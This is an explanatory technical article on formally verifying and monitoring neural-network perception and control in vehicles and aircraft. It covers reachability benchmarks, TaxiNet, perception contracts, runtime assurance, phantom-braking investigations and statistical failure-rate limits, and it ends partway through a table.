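In the cruise-control benchmark, a car is 79 to 100 m behind another when the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's speed, a total of 52 m at 30 m/s. All four tools proved this in a few seconds or less. The table gives some results for three of them. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable.

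| System and property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: safe gap for 5 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor: reaches its altitude and holds it | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no answer |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no answer |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
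| Aeroplane: stays level and on course for 2 s | counterexample, 6.8 s | counterexample, 6.1 s | counterexample, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking: keeps to a speed limit for 40 s | no answer | – | no answer |

Overestimation builds up because each step starts from the overestimated result of the one before. If each step widened a set by a spurious 5 per cent (an invented figure), the set would be 11 times too wide after 50 steps, the number in the cruise-control benchmark, and about 40 billion times too wide after 500, the number in a benchmark about balancing a pole on a moving cart. CORA could prove the pole benchmark only after the range of each starting value was cut to 40 per cent of its original size. In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's computed sets grew uncontrollably.

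The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the list of proved, disproved and open cases hardly changed. The tools improved mainly in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

An engineer could add the braking contract to the cruise-control benchmark by letting the distance the controller receives differ from the true distance by up to 4 m at every step. The sets would become wider and the method would stay the same, but the hard part is justifying the 4 m bound.

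### A generative model in place of the camera

Researchers have tried several ways to connect the true state with the network's estimate. Many used the same test case, a network called TaxiNet that helps an aircraft follow the centre line while taxiing. TaxiNet takes an image from an onboard camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing developed an experimental system of this kind, and other researchers have built smaller versions.

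Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.) They worked in five steps:

1. They took 10,000 images in a flight simulator along 200 metres of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centre line and up to 30° off course. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
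2. They trained a generator to draw such images from four numbers, which are the position, the heading, and two numbers for everything else, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
3. They joined the generator to the network under test. The result was a single network with four inputs instead of 128.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest possible steering angle for each cell.
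5. From these angles they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

With p̂ for the estimated distance in metres and θ̂ for the estimated heading in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the line and parallel to it. A correct estimate gives a steering angle of 1.48° back towards the line. If the estimated distance ranges from 1 to 3 m over all the images the generator can draw for that cell, the angle ranges from 0.74° to 2.22°, and the proof has to allow for every angle in between.

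The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading is not too far off. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. After that, the set of reachable cells no longer changed from one step to the next, so the aircraft stays in that region permanently.

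All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. To test the generator, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the closest image it could produce to each training image. For the generator they used, the worst match differed slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. They also trained another generator that apparently produced only stretches of runway between the dashes of the centre line. The verifier would have worked with that generator too, but the proof would not have covered any image with a dash. The comparison can reveal this kind of gap, but not conditions missing from the training images, such as other weather or times of day.

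The overestimation problem from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks also appears here. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces it by treating two control steps as one calculation. It reports a taxiing case with coarser cells in which the older method could not prove safety even for the first three seconds, while the two-step method could. It also handles colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The link to real images has improved more slowly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established mathematical model of the range of images a system might meet.

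### Camera geometry in place of a generator

For simple scenes, an engineer can write down how the camera forms an image. An object of width W at distance d appears in the image with a width, in pixels, of

w = f · W / d

where f is a constant of the camera. Take f = 1,000 and a runway 30 m wide. The runway is 50 pixels wide in the image at a distance of 600 m and 100 pixels wide at 300 m. If the software measures this width to within one pixel, its distance estimate lies between 588 and 612 m in the first case and between 297 and 303 m in the second. This gives a perception contract that follows from geometry and one assumption about the measurement. The permitted error shrinks as the aircraft comes closer, which is convenient for a landing.

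According to *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), Santa Cruz and Shoukry used camera geometry to analyse an automated landing system. They modelled the relation between the aircraft's position and its view of the runway as a neural network, then joined it to the network that controls the aircraft so they could analyse both together. Li and colleagues consider the guarantees strong, but point out that the model takes expertise to build and fits only one application.

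The formula describes the edges of a runway in a clean picture. It leaves out snow on the paint, a shadow parallel to the edge and a lorry on the tarmac. In those cases, the assumption that the software measures the width to within one pixel may fail. A learned generator can reproduce such things if they occur in its training images, but the formula has the advantage that an expert can read it and see what it omits.

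### Probabilities from a table of errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided modelling images by replacing the camera and the network with a single confusion matrix, a table of how often the network makes each mistake. They built it by running Boeing's TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. They sorted the headings into three classes and counted how often TaxiNet estimated each class for each true class.

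| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers five classes of position. The researchers used the percentages as probabilities in a model of the aircraft and its controller. A probabilistic model checker, a program that adds up the probabilities of all possible runs, then computed how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway (more than 8 m from the line) or turn too far (more than 35°).

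Multiplying the published probabilities by hand shows how an error can develop. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256, the network gets the position right but estimates that the aircraft points left, so the controller turns it right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. With probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036, the network estimates that it is on the line and pointing left, and the controller turns it right again, past the limit. This path has a probability of 0.9 per cent, and all paths that exceed the limit total about 1 per cent after two steering decisions. The model is crude, because it has only three headings and counts any two right turns of this kind as too sharp, so the figure shouldn't be read as a prediction for a real aircraft.

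The model checker took less than 0.1 seconds for runs of 30 steps. But the percentages are only estimates from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the results. That calculation covered no more than four steps in two hours. It also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as taking left for right, although a mistake absent from 2,101 images could still have a true rate of about 0.14 per cent.

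A more serious problem is that the model draws an independent error at every step. If the network mistakes right for left in 10.7 per cent of images, the probability of three such errors in a row is about 0.1 per cent when they are independent. If the errors are all caused by a low sun that stays in view from one image to the next, the probability could be close to 10.7 per cent.

The method also assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network was right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for one other class in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and made the same mistake in 621. A proof based on the bright table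 would be badly wrong in the dark, and one based on an average of the two tables would fit neither condition.

### Assumptions derived from the safety property

Engineers can also start from the safety property and work out what the network has to achieve. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet. The researchers model the aircraft and its controller, and let the perception system return any estimate at any time. A tool then finds the sequences of estimates that would lead to an accident. Ruling out only those sequences gives the weakest assumption under which the aircraft is safe.

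The controller in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues is simple enough to do part of this by hand. An aircraft that already points right must not receive another command to turn right. Given the controller's rules, this means that while the aircraft points right, the network must never return either of these estimates:

- on the line and pointing left
- left of the line and pointing left or straight

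Every other mistake is harmless as far as this limit is concerned. For example, the network may report "straight" for an aircraft that points right, as long as it doesn't also place the aircraft left of the line. This condition is therefore much easier to meet than one that requires correct headings.

The proof is valid for any network that satisfies its assumption, but TaxiNet still doesn't. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the study assumes, the published tables imply that when the aircraft is pointing right, a violation occurs in about 4 per cent of images if it is just right of the line and about 25 per cent if it is just left.

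The result is still useful as a requirement. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such assumptions to train and test networks. It also describes a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so a runtime monitor can check it without knowing the aircraft's true position.

### Contracts fitted to data

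The braking contract allowed the same 4 m error everywhere, which is wasteful if the network is much more accurate in some places than in others. In the contracts that Li and colleagues use, M(x) is the set of estimates permitted when the true state is x, and it can have a different size for each x. The contract must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every declared environment and state x, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
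- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe if the controller receives any estimate in M(x).

Together these imply, by induction over time steps, that the real system is safe. The vehicle starts inside the computed reachable set. If it is inside the set at one step, conformance ensures that the estimate is in M(x), and the set already includes every state that such an estimate can lead to. The vehicle is therefore still inside the set at the next step.

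The main test was an automated landing in simulation. The aircraft follows a 3° slope that begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 m. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The environment has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale) and the angle of the sun.

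The algorithm samples about 40,000 combinations of state and environment, runs the real perception software on each, and fits M(x) to the errors. It then computes the reachable set. If this set extends outside the permitted approach path, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a set of light conditions for which it could prove correctness.

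Perception depended on both ambient light and the sun's angle. It was generally poor when ambient light was below about 0.6 or above 1.15. When the sun stood at 14° to 23°, it was also poor in nearly normal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, because glare hid the points on the runway. Ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 was fine at those angles because the sun made up for the dimness. The aircraft stayed on the permitted path in all 30 simulated landings within the approved conditions, but left it in eight of the 10 outside them.

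Conformance was not complete, however. Only 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates lay inside the contract. A standard statistical inequality turns this into a claim about all conditions drawn from the same distribution:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here p̂ is the measured share, p the true one, n the number of samples and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. With p̂ = 0.924, n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the true share is at least 91.5 per cent. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to them. With this many samples the difference is probably small.)

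In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6 per cent of the estimates lay inside the contract. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 in a typical landing lay outside. The theorem requires every estimate to lie inside, so it strictly applied to hardly any of these landings, even though all of them went well. One of the 30 aircraft left the computed reachable set but stayed within the permitted path.

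In a second test, with a drone flying through gates, the contract covered only 72.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions stayed safe, and 19 of the 20 outside those conditions failed.

### Why a contract's truth depends on data

A verifier can't prove |d̂ − d| ≤ 4 m from the network alone, because the network's input is an image, which doesn't include the true distance d. Mitra and colleagues state that network verification tools cannot prove perception contracts, because these contracts relate the network's estimate to the truth behind an image, not to the image itself. Engineers have to check the contracts on data for which they know the truth.

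A verifier can use a generator or a geometric formula to prove the inequality for the modelled images, but checking whether the camera produces similar images requires data. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues instead compute how far the network's estimate can move when the image changes by a bounded amount, and use that limit in a proof about the controller. To do this, they assume that the estimate for the unchanged image is exactly right, which a robustness proof can't establish.

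Defenders of perception contracts accept that a perception system's conformance to its contract has to be tested empirically. Mitra and colleagues argue that contracts still help engineers find the conditions in which a system is safe, and so define its operational design domain. An engineer starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the proof succeeds. Contracts also let engineers use decades of existing methods for verifying control systems, because everything outside the perception system is ordinary software and physics.

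The landing results support this reply. Few engineers would have guessed that glare makes nearly normal light worse than dim light at the same sun angle, and the failures outside the approved region suggest that its boundary is roughly right. Testing alone could have found the glare problem, but it would not have shown how large an error the controller can tolerate. The proof establishes this limit, and it stays valid for any replacement network that meets the same contract.

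Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who is more cautious about the data, told Quanta Magazine in early 2024 that one of the biggest challenges would be determining the uncertainty in the estimates themselves, since most errors arise in things that people think they know. At the time, Boeing was planning to try the approach on an experimental aircraft, and the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Li and colleagues also warn that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that checks the guarantee against data from the place where the system will operate.

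The approved region also has to apply outside the simulator, but its limits are graphics settings, such as an ambient light of 0.6. Before an airline could use such a limit, somebody would have to convert it into a reading that an aircraft instrument can take, and show that the perception software fails at the same reading on a real runway.

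## What can be guaranteed when an input falls outside the specification?

The proof about the automated landing covers only the approved light conditions. If the sun moves outside them during an approach, an engineer can still guarantee something, but only without relying on the network. In runtime assurance, an unverified component controls the vehicle while a simple, verified monitor checks the vehicle's state. If the vehicle comes too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a verified fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends using such a layer alongside proof and testing while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

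The unverified component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying. It detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

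### The condition to prove

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is allowed, but no brakes can save it. A safe state is one from which the fallback can avoid a collision permanently. The engineer therefore has to prove that

from every state in which the monitor leaves the network in control, the fallback can still reach safety.

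The car from the previous section, whose brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it at 5 m/s², is a convenient example. If it keeps its speed v during the delay, the distance it needs to stop is

D(v) = 0.5v + v²/10

which is 50 m at 20 m/s. The car is in a safe state if its distance d from a stationary obstacle is at least D(v).

Suppose the monitor checks the state ten times a second. Between two checks the network could do the worst possible thing, which is to accelerate at the car's maximum of, say, 3 m/s². The speed would rise by 0.3 m/s and the car would cover 0.1v + 0.015 m. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if

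d − 0.1v − 0.015 ≥ D(v + 0.3)

At 20 m/s this requires 53.4 m, and at 30 m/s it requires 110 m. At any shorter distance the monitor orders full braking.

The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe state. If the inequality holds at a check, the car will still be in a safe state at the next one, whatever the network does. If it doesn't hold, the fallback takes over from a safe state and stops the car in time.

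This argument doesn't use the camera image, so the guarantee covers every image, including images of a sign half covered in snow or a sticker designed by an attacker. It also holds when the network changes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after an update. They still want some confidence in the main controller. A car whose network triggers full braking every few minutes would satisfy the theorem but be impractical to drive.

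The physical assumptions are that the monitor has the correct values of d and v, the obstacle is stationary, and the brakes work as modelled. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car would need 210 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the 53.4 m threshold would be far too short.

### Simplex, filters and shields

The Simplex architecture switches between an advanced controller and a verified fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha and reports that it has spread to flight control and spacecraft.

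A simple switch can be abrupt. Another kind of runtime assurance, a filter, changes the network's command as little as safety allows. Suppose the car is 52 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². The Simplex monitor above would already have triggered full braking. A filter that checks the actual command would reduce the acceleration to zero, because after 0.1 seconds at constant speed the car would be exactly 50 m away and could still stop. Machine-learning researchers often call such filters shields, particularly when they also protect a system during training.

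ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers the use of runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. The 2017 version applied to unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision broadened it to aircraft systems in general. Its architecture includes a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that prepares the data they use. An applicant still has to justify the thresholds and recovery functions for the particular aircraft.

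Proving that the fallback is safe is easy for a car that brakes in a straight line but can be hard for several aircraft flying close together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this advance proof with checks during operation. Before a command takes effect, the system checks that the fallback has a complete plan for reaching safety afterwards. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

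Components interact, so giving each one its own safeguard is not enough either. In a car, one safeguard might brake to avoid an obstacle ahead while another prevents braking to protect the car behind. The 2017 Simplex paper handles such conflicts through contracts, in which each component guarantees something provided the others keep their guarantees.

### A small verified layer around a large robot model

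A shield that checks every command takes time at each step, and the command it substitutes may work poorly for the task. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tries to establish before deployment where a robot needs a shield.

The robot's controller has two parts. A large model takes the camera image and an instruction, such as which coloured area to drive to, and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons takes this list and the readings from safety sensors, and outputs the action. For an indoor robot, the safety readings are 11 distances measured by laser across the half-circle in front of it.

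The verifier examines only the small network. It checks that a property, such as the robot not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead, holds for every list of numbers the large model could send. A misread image or misunderstood instruction therefore can't break a verified property. Where the verifier certifies the small network, the robot executes the network's actions unchanged. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

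In simulation, the verifier certified between 78.9 and 99.4 per cent of the input domain, depending on the task. No safety violations occurred in any test run with the shield, which replaced at most 1.13 per cent of actions. For one robot, however, the share of completed tasks fell from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent, which seems a large drop for so few interventions.

Corsi and colleagues ran 18 trials with the shield on a physical robot and had no collisions. Without the shield, the robot collided in 27.8 per cent of trials. It completed 61.1 per cent of its tasks with or without the shield. The difference in collisions is encouraging, but 18 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 15 per cent.

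The certificate is also weaker than an ordinary proof. In the simulated tasks, it guarantees with 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region by volume is unsafe. A robot doesn't visit all parts of that region equally often. If the unsafe part corresponded to a doorway the robot uses every minute, it would enter that part far more often than the percentage suggests.

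Corsi and colleagues restrict their method to rules that the safety sensors can check. A laser can measure the distance to a table, but it can't check a rule against leaving a glass near the edge. The guarantee also assumes properly calibrated sensors.

### The monitor has to see the obstacle too

The braking proof assumed that the monitor receives the true distance d. In a car, the obvious source of this distance is the perception system that the monitor was supposed to guard against. Suppose a lorry is 40 m ahead and the network reports a clear road for 200 m. The monitor compares 200 m with 53.4 m and leaves the network in control, applying its rule correctly to a false distance. A perception contract would limit the error, but the contract may fail when the image is strange.

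Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional monitors often rely on the perceived state being correct. That can be reasonable in a factory, where a robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to anything its laser detects. A car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two. Stopping for everything would make a car of little use, and a rule about raw camera pixels would bring back the problem of defining a pedestrian.

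One response is to check the perception system's output for behaviour that makes no sense. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a framework called FAME that generates such monitors from system requirements. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. For example:

always, if an object is a pedestrian closer than 30 m, then within 0.1 s the confidence exceeds 0.8

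A program turns the formula into monitoring code that stores only as much recent data as the rule needs. In the test, the monitor used less than 0.1 per cent as much processor time as the perception network.

Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector and a monitor for it in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images while a pedestrian was within 30 m. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

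| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 29 of 31 (93.5%) | about 79% to 99% |
| False alarms in ordinary runs | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

If each run lasted one minute, a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about two needless interventions an hour, so the test doesn't show that false alarms are rare enough for use in a car. The detection rate also partly results from the test's design, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the rule on which they had based the monitor.

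The two misses show the limits of checking outputs. In both, the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of every object, but a monitor on the road has no such labels. The monitor did catch a pedestrian who disappeared in glare for 12 images, because the detector had already detected that person. Without that earlier detection, the monitor would have had no track to follow.

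ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B. Yang and Wang argue that a monitor verified to ASIL B could support a perception function rated ASIL D, but under this rule the network must reach ASIL B too. If the network is not counted toward the requirement, the monitor and its fallback must meet ASIL D by themselves.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

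Another approach is to detect images unlike those the network learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores each image for familiarity and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. For example, the detector accepts an image if the network gives "lorry" a probability of 0.97, but raises an alarm if the highest probability is 0.41. Other detectors compare the values computed inside the network with those that the training images produced.

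Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence, and that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. A network may recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume but miss one in an ordinary grey coat. They therefore recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers. However, some unfamiliar inputs are certain to produce a wrong answer, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs.

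Researchers commonly compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. The detector then raises false alarms on the remaining 5 per cent, which for a camera taking 30 images a second is 5,400 an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove only the momentary ones. An engineer can also lower the threshold, at the cost of missing more of the unfamiliar images. (FAME's rates don't show how well such detectors work, because its monitor checks rules about outputs and doesn't judge familiarity.)

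There is a theoretical obstacle as well. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general. "Learnable" here means that, as the number of familiar training examples grows, the learner's error approaches that of the best detector in its family, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. Their paper shows that this fails under either of two conditions:

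- The familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, so that the same image could belong to either group.
- The two groups never overlap, but the detectors in the family have limited complexity while the range of inputs they can accept as familiar is infinite.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect because the learner is trained only on familiar examples. The same training set is compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar input, and the learner has to choose one detector for all of them. That detector will classify some unfamiliar inputs as familiar, even though another detector in the family would have classified them correctly.

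Detection can still be learnable if the problem restricts which unfamiliar inputs may occur, or if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family includes essentially every way of sorting them. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for any practical family to come close to including every way of sorting them. The theorem allows a detector that works well for fog, because engineers can collect examples of fog, but it rules out a general method that works for every kind of input nobody anticipated.

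### A second, simpler sensor

The usual solution is to give the monitor its own sensor. Radar, or its laser-based equivalent lidar, can measure the distance to an object without a trained network having to recognise it. The proof then depends on an error bound for a physical measurement, which is much easier to test than one for a network that processes images.

The engineer also has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one real obstacle in 1,000 and each report one false obstacle per 1,000 km. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses only one in a million, provided the errors are independent, but it brakes needlessly twice per 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both agree, needless braking almost disappears, but the car misses about two obstacles in 1,000. Under either rule, adding the second sensor reduces one kind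 of error and increases the other. It can reduce both only if the system can determine which sensor is right.

Simple sensors also depend on ordinary software. In 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks because their radar could mistake objects in the left lane for vehicles in the truck's path. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default radar mounting position that was too far to the left. The truck would have braked for a vehicle in another lane even if every distance measurement had been correct.

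### Phantom braking in the regulator's files

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has investigated phantom braking in several makes of car and truck. The counts below come from different kinds of report and depend on publicity and fleet size, so readers can't use them to rank the manufacturers.

| Vehicles (model years) | Regulatory step | Reports | Reported crashes |
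|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (2021–22) | closed without action, June 2026 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (2017–22) | investigation upgraded, April 2024 | 1,294 consumer complaints | 47 from all sources |
| Honda Insight and Passport (2019–23) | investigation upgraded, January 2025 | 475 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | investigation opened, 2023 | hundreds | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz (2025–26) | recall, May 2026 | 376 | 4 |

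When NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in February 2022, it had 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars were covered (NHTSA, 2022), a number that grew to 695,000 by the end. According to the closing document (NHTSA, 2026), drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunshine and shadows on the road. The slowdowns occurred under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and were separate from automatic emergency braking.

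NHTSA didn't establish a cause. It noted that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which suggests but doesn't prove a link. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and by 2025 the number of reported incidents had fallen to 19 a year. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not rule out a defect.

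A short calculation makes the lack of crashes less surprising. If the driver behind copies the first car's braking after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

speed lost × reaction time

If a car slows by 15 miles per hour (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind takes one second to react, a 25 m gap shrinks by 6.7 m, to about 18 m. A full stop from 30 m/s would close the gap completely. Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless car has nobody to do that, and Land Line reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University has found phantom braking in driverless cars too.

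The Honda record is more serious. NHTSA (2022) opened the case with 278 complaints and six reported crashes among about 1.7 million vehicles. When it upgraded the case two years later, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limitations, while many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. NHTSA counted three crashes in a separate case about the Insight and Passport, which *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) listed as pending, with no recall.

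Trucks have a worse record of reported injuries and deaths. Land Line reports that the files on Freightliner and Western Star included 13 alleged injuries and one fatal crash when the investigation began.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, Hyundai attributes its recall to "conservatively tuned" camera software that can brake earlier than the driver expects. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) reports four cases in which a car following closely hit a Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. The recall covers 421,078 vehicles, and the remedy is a software update (NHTSA, 2026).

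### Missed braking and needless braking

Regulators also want cars to brake more often when they should. A 2024 US rule requires new passenger vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that activates at up to 90 miles per hour and avoids collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

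The two errors are linked by a threshold. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, H the harm from hitting it and h the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × h

If failing to brake when necessary does 50 times as much harm as braking needlessly (H = 50h), the car should brake whenever the probability p that braking is necessary exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. When p is at that threshold, 50 of every 51 interventions would be needless. A designer who weighs the harms correctly may therefore build a car that brakes for shadows. Better perception can reduce both kinds of error by bringing p close to 0 or 1 in more cases, whereas moving the threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common.

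A milder first response reduces h. Suppose the car at 20 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for one second while the camera takes 30 more images. The car covers 19 m, slows to 18 m/s and then needs 41.4 m for a full stop, so it must start reacting 60.4 m from the obstacle instead of 50 m. If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the gap to a car behind whose driver reacts within a second shrinks by only about 2 m. This works only for obstacles the system can detect early enough.

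### When stopping isn't safe

The braking proof treated a stationary car as safe. On a motorway, that holds only if the drivers behind can stop too. If they can't, braking earlier doesn't help, because the danger comes from stopping. A proof that covers collisions both in front and behind needs an assumption about how the drivers behind follow and react, which the car can't enforce.

An aircraft has no equivalent of standing still, so its fallback has to keep it flying. For Auto GCAS, the counterpart of stopping distance is the height the aircraft loses before it climbs again. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45° at 206 m/s (400 knots), takes 1.5 seconds to roll level, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g across its flight path. It loses about 218 m during the roll. The pull-up follows an arc with a radius of

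206² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,080 m

and costs another 316 m. The monitor must take over at least 534 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the aircraft's position and in the terrain map.

After that manoeuvre the aircraft is safe only for a while, because it may be flying towards a mountain or another aircraft and will eventually run out of fuel. An F-16 pilot who regains consciousness can take over, but a pilotless aircraft needs a fallback that can also fly it to a runway and land it. If that landing relies on a camera, the fallback has the same kind of perception problem as the system it replaces.

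The fallback also cannot intervene whenever a reading looks dangerous, because the reading may be wrong. The functions that pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72 were safeguards reacting to a stall that wasn't happening.

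## Can statistical evidence reach the failure rates that integrity levels demand?

When a proof can't cover every image a camera may capture, engineers can still run the system for a long time and count its failures. For the strictest integrity levels, showing that the failure rate is low enough would take longer than any test programme could last.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

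e^(−λn)

If λ were 3/n, this would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. So after n hours without a failure, an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that

λ ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the upper limits of several integrity levels and to the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 10,000 units |
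|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
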